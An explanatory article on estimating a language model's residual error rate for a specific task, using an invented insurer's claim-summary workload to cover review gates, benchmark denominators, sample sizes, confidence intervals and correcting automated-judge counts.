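# Measuring a language model's error rate on a specific task and deciding which outputs people review

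## What is the residual error rate, and why can a public benchmark not supply it?

The raw error rate is the share of a language model's outputs on a task, such as extracting figures from contracts, that are wrong before any check or review. The residual error rate is the share still wrong when an organisation uses them, after all automatic checks and human review. The residual rate depends on the model, on which outputs people read and on how well they read them.

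### An example workload

Suppose an insurer has a model write a short summary of each claim file, 10,000 a month. The figures in this example are invented. The insurer counts a summary as wrong if it contains a mistake that could change how staff handle the claim. Of the 10,000 summaries, 800 are wrong, a raw error rate of 8%.

Nobody knows in advance which 800 these are, but the insurer has a routing signal, which is any score available as soon as the model finishes that helps decide whether a person should review the output. The model's stated confidence is one example. A gate is a rule that accepts an output without review when its routing signal passes a threshold. Here the gate accepts 7,000 summaries and sends the other 3,000 to claims staff. The share accepted without review, 70%, is the coverage.

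Of the 7,000 accepted summaries, 210 are wrong. That makes an accepted error rate of 3%, which the research literature calls selective risk. The remaining 590 wrong summaries are among the 3,000 that staff review. Reviewers miss things too, and in this example they correct 80% of the wrong summaries in front of them, which is 472, and let 118 through. So 210 + 118 = 328 wrong summaries go into use, and the residual error rate is 3.3%. In general:

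residual error rate = coverage × accepted error rate + (1 − coverage) × error rate after review

With the insurer's numbers, the error rate after review is 118 / 3,000, or 3.9%, and the sum is 0.70 × 3.0% + 0.30 × 3.9% = 3.3%.

The raw error rate does not appear in the formula. It limits the number of errors but does not determine where they end up. The table below holds coverage at 70% and the reviewers at 80%, and changes only the gate and, in the last row, the model.

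| Case | Raw error rate | Wrong among 7,000 accepted | Wrong among 3,000 reviewed | Missed in review | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example workload | 8% | 210 | 590 | 118 | 3.3% |
| Gate no better than chance | 8% | 560 | 240 | 48 | 6.1% |
| Sharper gate | 8% | 70 | 730 | 146 | 2.2% |
| Worse model, sharper gate | 10% | 100 | 900 | 180 | 2.8% |

The model in the last row makes a quarter more mistakes than the insurer's current model, but fewer remain in the outputs the insurer uses because its mistakes are easier to detect.

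If reviewers correct a fixed share of the wrong outputs they see and add no errors of their own, the residual error rate equals the raw error rate × (1 − catch rate × share corrected). The catch rate is the share of all wrong outputs that a check flags, here 590 of 800, or 74%. Even if staff reviewed every summary, 8% × (1 − 0.80) = 1.6% would still be wrong, because staff correct only 80% of the wrong summaries they see. The check also makes staff read some correct summaries unnecessarily. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that it flags, is 2,410 of 9,200, or 26%.

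Real systems with nearly equal raw accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case the agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% for agent and reviewers together, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore required 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, about a third more than Sonnet 5. A target of 76% is far too low for most clinical purposes, and the result covers only one workflow and one kind of review policy (the full rule that decides which outputs the organisation accepts and which it sends to another model or to a person).

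### What counts as an error

The 8% in the example depends on what counts as wrong. The kind of error that gets the most attention is hallucination, where an output or a claim in it is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. For example, a summary may give a date of accident that isn't in the claim file. An omission, such as leaving out that the policy had lapsed, may cost the insurer more, even if every sentence in the summary is true. The model may also add up the repair invoices wrongly, or summarise the wrong file because a search step fetched it.

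*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination purely as a lack of grounding and distinguishes it from retrieval errors, stale training data and faulty reasoning because these reflect different abilities. That is sensible for a study of hallucination, but an operator has to count all four problems, since each one gives somebody a wrong summary. Some workflows need an even wider definition of failure. Chatrath and colleagues allow each workflow to count a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not ground it in evidence or skipped a required procedure.

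A person or a model must also label outputs right or wrong to estimate the error rate. A model that does this is called a judge. A verifier is a check that runs on each output to decide whether a person reviews it. One model can do both jobs, but its mistakes as a judge distort the reported error rate, while its mistakes as a verifier let wrong summaries into use or waste reviewers' time.

### Two benchmarks and their denominators

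A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. The results of two recent benchmarks include a figure called the "hallucination rate".

HalluHard, a benchmark published by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, for three turns in total, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge searches for each source, reads its full text where it can, and marks the claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. The rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims checked. Coding answers seldom carry citations, so for those the judge looks for invented packages, imports and function calls, and the rate is the share of responses that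 contain at least one. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer versions, hallucinated at a rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The rate with web search was the lowest of any configuration in the study.

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its questions have short, exact answers (a number, a name, a date) and cover 42 professional topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models get no documents or search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original, and Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

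In November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The page defines the rate as incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted). Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

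| Benchmark | Model | Published rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 60.0% | Claims checked (in coding, responses) |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | Claims checked (in coding, responses) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Questions not answered fully correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | Questions not answered fully correctly |
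| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Command A+ | 14% | Questions not answered fully correctly |

The rows count different things on different questions, so a buyer can learn almost nothing about the models from the gap between 4% and 60%. The two lowest figures also belong to models that Google released only to selected users at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

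### Why the rates do not carry over

A model's error rate depends on its inputs. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate on HalluHard ranged from 25.7% in coding to 85.6% on medical guidelines, and the headline 60.0% is the plain average of the four subjects. An organisation whose inputs are half legal and half coding would get 35% from the same data. Rates vary even more between benchmarks. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on LongFact, an older test of long answers, while GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was 71.8%. They attribute the difference to subject matter, since LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, while HalluHard focuses on obscure ones. Benchmark builders also select for difficulty. When Artificial Analysis made version 1.1 of its benchmark, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though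 the models had not changed. An insurer's claim files have not been selected this way, so a benchmark rate may be far too high for them, or too low if the files are harder than anything in the test.

The source documents matter as much. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but on legal cases only from 44.8% to 33.0%. In coding the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, though with 600 responses in each condition that difference could be due to chance. The insurer's model is given the claim file, and its output must be faithful to that file. AA-Omniscience gives the model no documents, so it does not test that.

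Settings and prompts also change the measured error rate. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so a buyer who relies on the figure for one setting but deploys another may be off by about 20 points. In subjects that required citations, rates rose in later turns of the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell as the questions narrowed.

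The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a faulty reference in 7.0% of its claims on research questions, but in 29.5% the cited source did not support the content. The lower rate is the relevant one only if the references just need to exist. The unit matters just as much. HalluHard's rate is mostly per claim, and the insurer's is per summary. If 30% of claims are wrong and every output contains five claims, the share of outputs with at least one wrong claim can be anywhere from 30%, if the errors are concentrated in the same outputs, to 100%, if they are spread evenly. If errors were independent, it would be 83%. A published per-claim average does not show where a given task falls in that range. It also excludes omissions, because the judge can only check claims that the model made.

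AA-Omniscience's treatment of refusals is its most confusing feature for readers. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. A model that declined every question would therefore have a rate of zero. In an earlier edition of the table, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the best at 1%, which means that it declined or partially answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were wrong about equally often when they gave an answer, although their hallucination rates were 26% and 81%. Haiku got 16% of all questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%, so 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong,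 leaving partial answers aside.

The same arithmetic on the November 2026 figures shows how two models near the top of the ranking differ. The net score on AA-Omniscience is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and between 4% and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Which model suits the insurer depends on what happens to an unanswered question. If it goes to a person who can deal with it, Carbon's lower rate of wrong answers is a considerable advantage. If nobody deals with it, the insurer should count the omission as an error. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confused net score with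 hallucination rate. It called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on net score, and Argon had the lower hallucination rate.

A model can score better than its predecessor on a benchmark and still do worse on a particular job. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model's hallucination rate had dropped 38 percentage points from its predecessor's. In The Decoder's own fact-checking test, however, the new model verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than its predecessor and far fewer than two rivals that ranked below it on the index. The test was an informal first trial and deserves little weight as a measurement, but fact-checking was the job the newsroom had in mind.

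Benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, provided that the buyer looks at results for the subject nearest to their own task. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models across their six domains came from three different laboratories, and they advise choosing by use case. But even a benchmark that exactly matched the insurer's files, prompt and definition of an error would supply only the 8%. The 3% among accepted summaries depends on the insurer's gate, and the 3.9% after review depends on its staff, so people have to measure both by checking a sample of the insurer's own outputs.

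## How many outputs must people check to know the error rate?

A few hundred outputs are enough for most purposes. If people check 400 of the insurer's summaries and find 32 wrong, the estimated raw error rate is 8%, and the true rate is probably between about 5.7% and 11.1%. To show that a rate is below about 1%, they need to check 300 outputs and find no errors. These margins account only for random sampling error. A vague definition of an error, an unrepresentative sample or careless labels can shift the estimate by more than these margins, and checking more outputs doesn't fix those problems.

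### Writing down what counts as an error

The insurer defines an error as a mistake that could change how staff handle the claim, but sensible people could disagree about whether leaving out a second driver counts. A rubric is a written set of rules that settles such cases before labelling starts. For claim summaries, it would list the facts whose omission counts as an error, name the documents raters may consult, and give worked examples of borderline cases. Two people can test the rubric on 30 or 40 summaries and rewrite the rules where their labels differ. Those summaries should not be included in the error-rate estimate.

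The rubric also needs a default for doubtful cases, which can matter more than anything else in the measurement. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from consultations. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, searched 565 notes for possible errors. It and a second model, GPT-5.5, then reviewed the candidate errors and rejected every one they could defensibly reject, with a third model to break ties. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The team then repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with the same model and settings, but with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one. The share of candidate errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of these notes counted as containing an error rose from 28% to 97%.

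The reviewers in that experiment were models, and people might not vary as much. But published audits by human reviewers also differ widely. Fox and colleagues compare four in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors found, and none measured how much its review standard affected the result.

### Choosing the unit

A low error rate per claim can add up to a high error rate per output. If each of 20 claims in an answer is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability 0.99^20 = 0.82, so 18% of answers contain an error. Similarly, if 8% of summaries contain an error and each summary makes 20 statements with independent errors, only about 0.4% of the statements are wrong.

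The insurer accepts or reviews whole summaries, so it should measure the error rate per summary. Raters may still mark individual statements, because that helps them find errors, but the insurer should then count the summaries with at least one marked statement.

The same count of errors can give two very different rates, depending on what it is divided by. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checked 213 prescriptions and raised 101 points about them. Of those points, 42 were hallucinations, each on a different prescription, so the error rate was 19.7% of prescriptions or 41.6% of points. A pharmacist deciding whether to trust one of the model's points needs the second rate. Fox and colleagues counted 618 verified findings in their 565 notes, but these came down to roughly 265 distinct errors because several search passes could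 report the same mistake. More than two thirds of the notes had no errors.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should be drawn at random, with equal probability, from all the summaries the deployed system produced during the period. Complaints are a poor substitute because they leave out the errors nobody noticed. A single day's summaries may miss the kinds of claim that arrive at the end of the month. The total volume hardly affects the margin of error, so checking 400 summaries out of 10,000 gives nearly the same margin as checking 400 out of 10 million.

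A random sample represents only the pool it came from. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, so its results may not hold for a patient who stayed a month.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, rather than live traffic, through the products, which let them compare all three on the same material. The share of notes with an error was 43.4% for recorded British consultations with actors as patients, 28.3% for American ones, and 18.3% and 13.5% for two sets of scenarios the team wrote. The overall rate of 31.3% depends on how many of each the team included, so a clinic would need to weight the rates by its own task distribution, the mix of inputs its system receives. The products also had no patient record, so they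 sometimes invented a patient's name or sex. Without the invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

The insurer also has to decide at which stage to sample. To measure the raw error rate, raters need the model's original summaries from an audit sample, which is a random sample of outputs that people check whatever the gate decided. To measure the residual error rate, they should check the versions that went into use after staff corrections. If 13 of 400 such versions were wrong, the estimated residual error rate would be 3.3%, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 5.5%.

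### Labelling the sample

Two people should label every sampled output without seeing each other's labels, the model's confidence or the gate's decision. Similarly, the 22 physicians in the San Francisco study evaluated summaries in duplicate, without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them.

The percentage of outputs on which two raters agree looks reassuring when errors are rare. If each rater marked a random 8% of summaries as wrong, they would still agree on 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

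kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters in the prescription study reached 0.86, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.96.

Suppose the insurer's two raters each mark 32 of the 400 summaries as wrong and agree on 95% of all labels, which gives a kappa of 0.66. This means both raters marked the same 22 summaries as wrong and disagreed about 20 others. The error rate is 5.5% if a summary counts as wrong only when both raters marked it, and 10.5% if one mark is enough. That gap is almost as wide as the whole confidence interval, so the insurer needs a rule for resolving disagreements before it sees the labels. For example, a third person can decide the 20 cases using the claim files. The insurer should still keep the original labels, because the disagreements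 show where the rubric is unclear.

Raters also need to see outputs that nobody suspects of being wrong. Fox and colleagues asked a physician on their team to judge 30 candidate errors, and the physician accepted 29. An outside clinician accepted all 16 in a separate set. The model reviewers had rejected some of these candidates. The team acknowledges that it cannot tell from these results whether nearly all the candidates were real errors or whether clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check.

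### From a count to an interval

If people check *n* outputs and find *k* errors, the estimated error rate is p = k / n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p) / n). For 32 errors in 400 outputs, the estimate is 8% and the standard error is 1.36 percentage points.

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors, here 5.3% to 10.7%. It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows approximately a normal distribution. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it contains every true rate that would put the observed p within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that true rate instead of at p. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

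[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the insurer's sample, this gives an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%. To halve its width, the insurer has to check about four times as many summaries.

| Outputs checked | Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 3.2% to 18.8% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 400 | 32 | 8% | 5.7% to 11.1% |
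| 1,600 | 128 | 8% | 6.8% to 9.4% |

The textbook 95% interval is unreliable when the sample contains few errors. If the sample contains none, the interval has zero width and includes only an error rate of 0%. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and a team checks 100 outputs. The team will find no errors 37% of the time, so the interval will miss the true rate at least that often, rather than the intended 5% of the time.

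Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook interval for evaluations with many questions. He considers bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, unnecessary in simple cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that many evaluations are too small for the textbook interval. It tested several kinds of interval by repeated sampling. All of them worked on large samples, but on small ones only Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about the rate, contained the true value about as often as they should.

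The paper's full title warns against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but even 400 outputs may be too few when errors are rare, because the number of errors matters too. With three errors in 400 outputs, the textbook interval runs from −0.1% to 1.6% and the Wilson interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. The Wilson interval takes no more work, so there is little reason to use the textbook interval for a single error rate.

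If people check n outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 / n, known as the rule of three. The bound is the value of r that solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which is the error rate at which a sample of n outputs would have no errors 5% of the time. For 300 outputs the bound is 1%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%. If one of the 300 outputs is wrong, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need to check about 475 outputs in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

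A model can fairly often fail a test that requires all 300 outputs to be right, even when its error rate is below the target. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the target, it will pass only 22% of the time. Planning for a larger sample and allowing a few errors is safer.

### Outputs that share a source

The formulas above treat each output as independent, but outputs about the same customer or document often are not, because one badly scanned invoice or unusual policy can cause errors in all of them. Statisticians call a group of related outputs a cluster. Checking ten summaries from one cluster gives less information about the error rate than checking ten unrelated summaries.

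Suppose the insurer picks 40 repair garages at random and checks ten claim summaries from each. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is then about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be for 400 summaries picked independently. Here *m* is the number of summaries checked per garage, and ρ measures how alike a garage's summaries are in being right or wrong. ρ is 0 if summaries from the same garage are no more alike than summaries from different garages, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With ρ = 0.1 the factor is 1.9, so the standard error rises from 1.36 to 1.87 points, and the 400 summaries give an estimate only about as precise as 210 independent ones would.

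A simple random sample of one month's summaries avoids this problem if the insurer only wants that month's error rate. To predict the rate for other customers, the insurer has to treat each customer as a cluster even with a simple random sample, because a few customers may account for many of the errors.

Accounting for clusters can greatly increase the standard error. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and treating each passage as a cluster gave 1.34, about three times as much. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of outputs in the same cluster. The term is positive when both outputs are better than average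 or both are worse.

A team can also bootstrap whole clusters. Each consultation had produced up to four notes, so Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations 10,000 times. Their interval was 27.0% to 35.6%, while treating the notes as independent would have given 27.6% to 35.3%. Clustering made little difference to the interval for the overall rate, but it mattered a great deal for some kinds of error. All 18 findings in which a scribe assigned an illness to the wrong relative came from a single consultation, so they give almost no information about how common that mistake is.

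### Using the routing signal to save labels

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, draws a random sample from each and weights the results by group size. The insurer's gate already provides two groups: the high-confidence 70% of outputs, which have an error rate of 3%, and the low-confidence 30%, which have a rate of 19.7%.

Suppose raters label 200 summaries from each group and find 6 and 39 errors. The estimated raw error rate is 0.70 × 3.0% + 0.30 × 19.5% = 7.95%. Simply dividing 45 errors by 400 would give 11.3%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many low-confidence summaries. The variance is the sum over the groups of

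(group's share of all outputs)² × p(1 − p) / (labels in the group)

At the true rates of 3% and 19.7%, the standard error is 1.19 percentage points, down from 1.36 for a simple random sample. The insurer would need about 517 randomly chosen labels to get the same standard error.

The saving depends on how the insurer divides the labels and on whether the routing signal works. The table compares the example workload with a case where the signal is useless and both groups have an error rate of 8%.

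| High-confidence / low-confidence labels | Standard error, example workload | Standard error, useless signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 400 | 1.36 points | 1.36 points |
| 280 / 120, in proportion to group size | 1.30 points | 1.36 points |
| 200 / 200 | 1.19 points | 1.46 points |
| 40 / 360 | 1.99 points | 3.03 points |

An equal split of the labels is close to the best possible for the example workload, but it does worse than a simple random sample if the signal is useless. Putting nearly all the labels where the errors seem to be is a bad idea in both cases, because 40 labels are too few to measure the high-confidence group, which makes up 70% of the outputs.

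*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of dividing a labelling budget on three sets of human preference judgments and on the answers of 19 question-answering systems. It recommends grouping outputs by automatic score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Disproportionate sampling sometimes gave larger gains, but it made the estimates less accurate where human judgments varied a lot despite confident automatic scores.

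Liu and colleagues also tried using a first batch of labels to decide how to split the rest. A cautious version improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight setups with preference data. For the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals calculated from all the labels together contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An insurer that wants a trustworthy interval should therefore fix the split before labelling starts.

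The best split also depends on which error rate the insurer wants to know. With six errors in 200 accepted summaries, the 95% interval for the accepted error rate is 1.4% to 6.4%. If the insurer cares about the accepted error rate, most of the labels should go to accepted summaries, even though this makes the estimate of the raw error rate less precise.

### When the labels are wrong

Raters make mistakes too, and their false alarms matter most when errors are rare. If raters catch 90% of wrong summaries and mark 3% of correct ones as wrong, the measured error rate is 0.90 × true rate + 0.03 × (1 − true rate).

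| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of marked summaries that are actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.0% | 28% |
| 3% | 5.6% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 87% |

These raters will never measure an error rate below 3%, however good the model becomes. Checking more outputs narrows the interval around their estimate but doesn't remove its bias.

If the insurer knows how often its raters err, it can correct the estimate:

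true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

When the true error rate is low, a small mistake about the raters' false-alarm rate can make the corrected estimate far too high. If the true error rate is 0.5% and the insurer believes its raters' false-alarm rate is 2% when it is really 3%, the corrected estimate is 1.6%, more than three times the true rate.

It is better to prevent the raters' mistakes. If two such raters made mistakes independently and a third person settled every disagreement correctly, the measured rate would be 8.0% when the true rate is 8%, and 0.6% when the true rate is 0.5%. The gain will be smaller in practice because real raters tend to overlook the same things, such as a missing fact that nothing in the summary hints at. Rechecking every marked summary removes false alarms and takes little work because so few summaries are marked.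 Finding the missed errors requires carefully rereading some unmarked summaries against the claim file.

The measured error rate can vary severalfold depending on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The vendor deliberately chose two methods that differed in sensitivity and treated the figures as bounds on the true rate.

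### A hospital tool said to hallucinate 12% of the time

In August 2026 Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on Epic IP Insights, a generative AI tool that summarises patients' notes in a hospital's electronic records. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across seven hospitals, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). Yesil Science's description does not explain how the researchers selected the encounters, so it is unclear how well they represent the tool's normal use.

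The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into small factual statements and flags those it classifies as hallucinated. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. The headline figure, 11.79%, is the share of 40,452 statements that the detector flagged.

Each summary contained about 60 statements, and the detector flagged about seven of them on average. The share of summaries with at least one flagged statement could be anywhere from about 12% to nearly 100%, depending on how the flagged statements were distributed. The headline "Twelve Percent of Time" suggests the lower figure, but the rate per statement isn't enough to tell which end of that range is closer to the truth.

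Yesil Science gives no confidence interval. Treating all 40,452 statements as independent would give an interval of 11.5% to 12.1%, which is too narrow because statements share summaries and many summaries share a patient. The detector's own errors are a bigger concern. Its labels matched the physicians' on 96.95% of the 295 statements in the five validation summaries and differed on nine. If about 12% of statements are hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would also match the physicians on about 88%. If the same pattern held in the other summaries, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to show which figure is closer, and Yesil Science does not report how many physicians judged them.

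The rate also excludes omissions, even though the tool analysed on average only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. When the researchers regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Anyone measuring such a tool should therefore label the stored summaries that clinicians read, since newly generated ones may contain different errors.

To estimate the error rate per summary, a hospital could have physicians label one randomly chosen summary from each of the 445 encounters. If the encounters were a random sample of the tool's use, the margin of error would be less than five percentage points either way, even at an error rate of 50%, where the margin is widest.

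## Can an automated judge replace the human labels?

An automated judge can't replace the human labels, but it can make the error-rate estimate from them more precise. A judge can cheaply label all 10,000 of the insurer's monthly summaries, but the share it marks as wrong may be several times the true error rate. People still have to label a few hundred summaries to find out how often the judge is mistaken. In the example below, combining 400 human labels with 10,000 judge labels gives an estimate about as precise as 570 human labels would give alone.

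### Why the raw count is biased

The judge's flag rate, the share of outputs it marks as wrong, includes both real errors and false alarms, just like a human rater's count. Suppose the judge flags 70% of wrong summaries and 5% of correct ones. If 2% of summaries are wrong, it flags 0.70 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.3%, more than three times the true rate.

| True error rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
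| 2% | 6.3% |
| 8% | 10.2% |
| 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 24.5% |

At a true error rate of 14.3%, the judge's missed errors and false alarms cancel out. Above that rate, the judge undercounts errors. It also understates improvements. If the insurer cut its error rate from 8% to 2%, a 75% drop, the flag rate would drop by only 38%.

Running the judge on more summaries only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. With 10,000 summaries and a flag rate of 10.2%, the usual 95% interval runs from 9.6% to 10.8% and excludes the true rate of 8%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw count almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the two kinds of mistake cancelled.

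### Three ways to correct the count

Suppose the judge flags 10.2% of 10,000 summaries. People label another 400 summaries drawn at random from the same task distribution, and the judge labels them too.

| Human label | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Correct | 20 | 348 | 368 |
| Total | 42 | 358 | 400 |

The human labels alone give an error rate of 8.0%. The judge's catch rate is 22 / 32 = 68.8%, and its false-alarm rate is 20 / 368 = 5.4%.

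The oldest correction is the same one that works for human raters' mistakes, with the judge's flag rate as the measured rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it is now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Here it gives an error rate of (10.2% − 5.4%) / (68.8% − 5.4%) = 7.5%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far the share of outputs the judge flags is off in the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the share it flags among the other outputs. It doesn't need the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. Among the 400 labelled summaries, the judge flagged 42 and people found 32 wrong, so the judge's share was 2.5 percentage points too high. The judge flagged 10.2% of the other summaries, so the PPI estimate is 10.2% − 2.5% = 7.7%.

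PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds only part of the information from the judge:

estimate = human error rate + λ × (flag rate among the 10,000 − flag rate among the 400)

With λ = 0 this is the human estimate, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The value of λ that gives the smallest variance is

λ = n / (n + m) × (error rate among flagged outputs − error rate among unflagged outputs)

where *n* is the number of outputs with only a judge label and *m* is the number that people labelled. In the example, λ is 10,000 / 10,400 × (22 / 42 − 10 / 358) = 0.48, and the estimate is 8.0% + 0.48 × (10.2% − 10.5%) = 7.9%. The judge happened to flag slightly more of the 400 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 contained slightly too many errors, so PPI++ lowers the estimate a little.

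The last column of the next table shows how many randomly chosen human labels would give the same standard error without a judge.

| Method | Estimated error rate | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 8.0% | 1.36 points | 400 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.5% | 2.04 points | about 175 |
| PPI | 7.7% | 1.40 points | about 375 |
| PPI++ | 7.9% | 1.13 points | about 570 |

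The estimates differ by much less than their standard errors, so only the standard errors give a reason to prefer one method. Plain PPI is no more precise than the human labels because the judge makes about as many mistakes as there are errors to count. In the labelled sample, people counted 32 errors, while PPI estimates the judge's average mistake from 20 false alarms and 10 missed errors. Rogan-Gladen is even less precise because it uses the 400 labels only to measure the judge and ignores that people found errors in 8% of the labelled outputs.

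If the judge answers only yes or no, the PPI++ estimate is easier to calculate. Among the labelled summaries, people found 52.4% of the flagged ones and 2.8% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Weighting these rates by the shares of flagged and unflagged summaries among all 10,400 gives the same 7.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples no standard estimator is more precise than this one, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample. The figure of 570 is slightly optimistic because the same 400 labels also determine λ.

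More judge labels would hardly help. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of summaries, the estimate from the 400 human labels would be only as precise as one from about 580 human labels without the judge. The limit is *m* / (1 − ρ²), where *m* is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, here 0.56. To get a more precise estimate, the insurer has to improve the judge or have people label more summaries.

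All these methods treat the human label as the truth, so the corrected estimate inherits any bias in the raters' labels.

### How good does the judge have to be?

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and wrong outputs equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any corrected estimate. The insurer's judge has a J of 0.63, with a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.80. Most of that uncertainty comes from the catch rate, because people found only 32 wrong summaries.

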